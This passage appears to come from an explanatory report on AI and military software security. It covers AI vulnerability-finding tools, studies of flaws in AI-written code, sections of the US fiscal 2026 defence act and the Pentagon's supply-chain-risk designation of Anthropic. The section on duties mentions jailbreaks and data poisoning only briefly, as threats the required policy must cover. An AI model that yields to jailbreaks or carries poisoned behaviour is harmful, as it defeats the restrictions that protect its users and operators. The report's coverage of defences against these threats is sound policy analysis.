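Who benefits depends partly on whether the attacker's and defender's tools find the same flaws. Suppose a program has 20 flaws and each side's tool finds 86% of them, the combined rate in DARPA's contest. If both tools miss the same flaws, a defender who repairs everything found leaves nothing for the attacker's tool to find. If their misses are unrelated, the defender leaves about three flaws on average, and the attacker has a 92% chance of finding at least one. Real tools presumably fall somewhere between these cases, and a defender should use several different tools and search again whenever a better one appears.

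Access to source code favours the defender for now, because an enemy may have only the compiled version of a military program, which is harder for AI tools to analyse. The defender does not have this advantage with open-source libraries, since an enemy can run the same tools on their source code.

Slow installation favours the attacker, because an enemy needs no approval to use a flaw. Systems in the final submitted patches in 45 minutes on average, but writing the patch was never the slowest step for an army. Even an instant patch would shorten the hypothetical 74-day update by at most three days. Faster discovery will therefore help an army much less than its enemy unless the army also speeds up the later steps.

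### Flaws in code written by AI

Early evidence suggested that AI assistants made code less secure. The National Academies committee describes a 2023 study by Perry and colleagues in which people with an assistant based on an early OpenAI model wrote significantly less secure code than people without one. Pearce and colleagues found that at least 40% of the code GitHub Copilot generated in their tests had one of the 25 most important types of weakness. Fu and colleagues put the share at 24% to 29% for AI-written code in public projects.

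Only the study by Perry and colleagues compared its results with those of people working without AI. Programmers write vulnerable code too, and the models learned from it, so a figure of 40% means little without the human rate for the same tasks. All three studies also examined early assistants. The committee reports that OpenAI's models rose from the 11th percentile in a programming contest in 2024 to the 99.8th in a February 2025 paper. But contest scores measure whether a program gives the right answer, and a decoder can handle every normal picture correctly and still lack a length check.

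DARPA's 2025 final provides a newer but narrower measurement. Even the better systems got some patches wrong after seeing the flaw and running tests, so the results do not justify accepting AI-written code unread. They are also weak evidence about new programs, where there is no triggering input to check against, and the final had no human programmers for comparison. It is therefore still unclear whether current models write fewer exploitable flaws than competent people.

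The number of flaws also depends on how much code is written. In studies that the committee cites, developers with Copilot completed 26% more tasks. They would have to reduce flaws per task by about 21% to keep the total number of flaws the same. The committee considers it irresponsible to rely on a system whose code nobody has looked at. Some automatic checks, such as the Rust compiler's rejection of unsafe uses of memory, apply whether a model or a person wrote the code.

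### Duties on buyers and suppliers

The US defence act for fiscal 2026 is meant to make such practices compulsory. According to the Congressional Research Service, section 1512 requires the Pentagon to establish a cybersecurity and governance policy for all its AI and machine-learning systems. The policy must cover data poisoning, counterfeit parts, unauthorized access and jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model to ignore its restrictions. It is supposed to extend existing cybersecurity rules, so programmes shouldn't end up with unrelated security processes for the code and the model.

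Section 1513 mandates physical and cybersecurity requirements for buying the AI systems it covers. This could correct one of the problems GAO found, contracts that didn't mention cybersecurity. A contract could require the drone's maker to supply source code, an inventory and a record of the training data, but the summary doesn't say that the final rules will demand any of these.

Under section 1533, a team from across the department must write a common framework for assessing AI models, with standards for performance, testing and security. Section 6601 makes the director of the National Security Agency responsible for guidance on protecting AI from theft or sabotage by foreign states, including through the supply chain.

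These sections require officials to write policies and guidance, and evidence that those reduce flaws can come only later. In April 2026, the Congressional Research Service still described the department's implementation as a matter for congressional oversight. Auditors could eventually check whether new contracts contain the requirements, but a better measure would be whether red teams find fewer serious flaws in systems bought under those contracts.

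Section 1532 of the act also bars the department from using AI from DeepSeek and from companies in China, Russia, Iran and North Korea, with waivers for purposes such as research and testing. This reduces the risk that a hostile government tampers with a model, but does not address accidental flaws in models from permitted suppliers.

### Anthropic's designation as a supply-chain risk

The Pentagon made its best-known decision about an AI supplier for a different reason. CNA reports that the department declared Anthropic a supply-chain risk after the two sides failed to agree on how it could use the company's models. Anthropic sued the Trump administration in March 2026 to reverse the designation. In May, Michael said the department still planned to remove Anthropic's products from its work in the coming months, even as it deployed Mythos.

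CNA's account links the designation to terms of use and mentions no vulnerability in Claude or tampering of the kind that affected LiteLLM. A company's terms can still be a supply problem, since an army needs to know that it can use what it has bought. But changing supplier for that reason doesn't remove flaws from the software. It may slow their removal if the department loses a good tool for finding them, although Michael expected OpenAI, xAI and Google to offer similar models soon.
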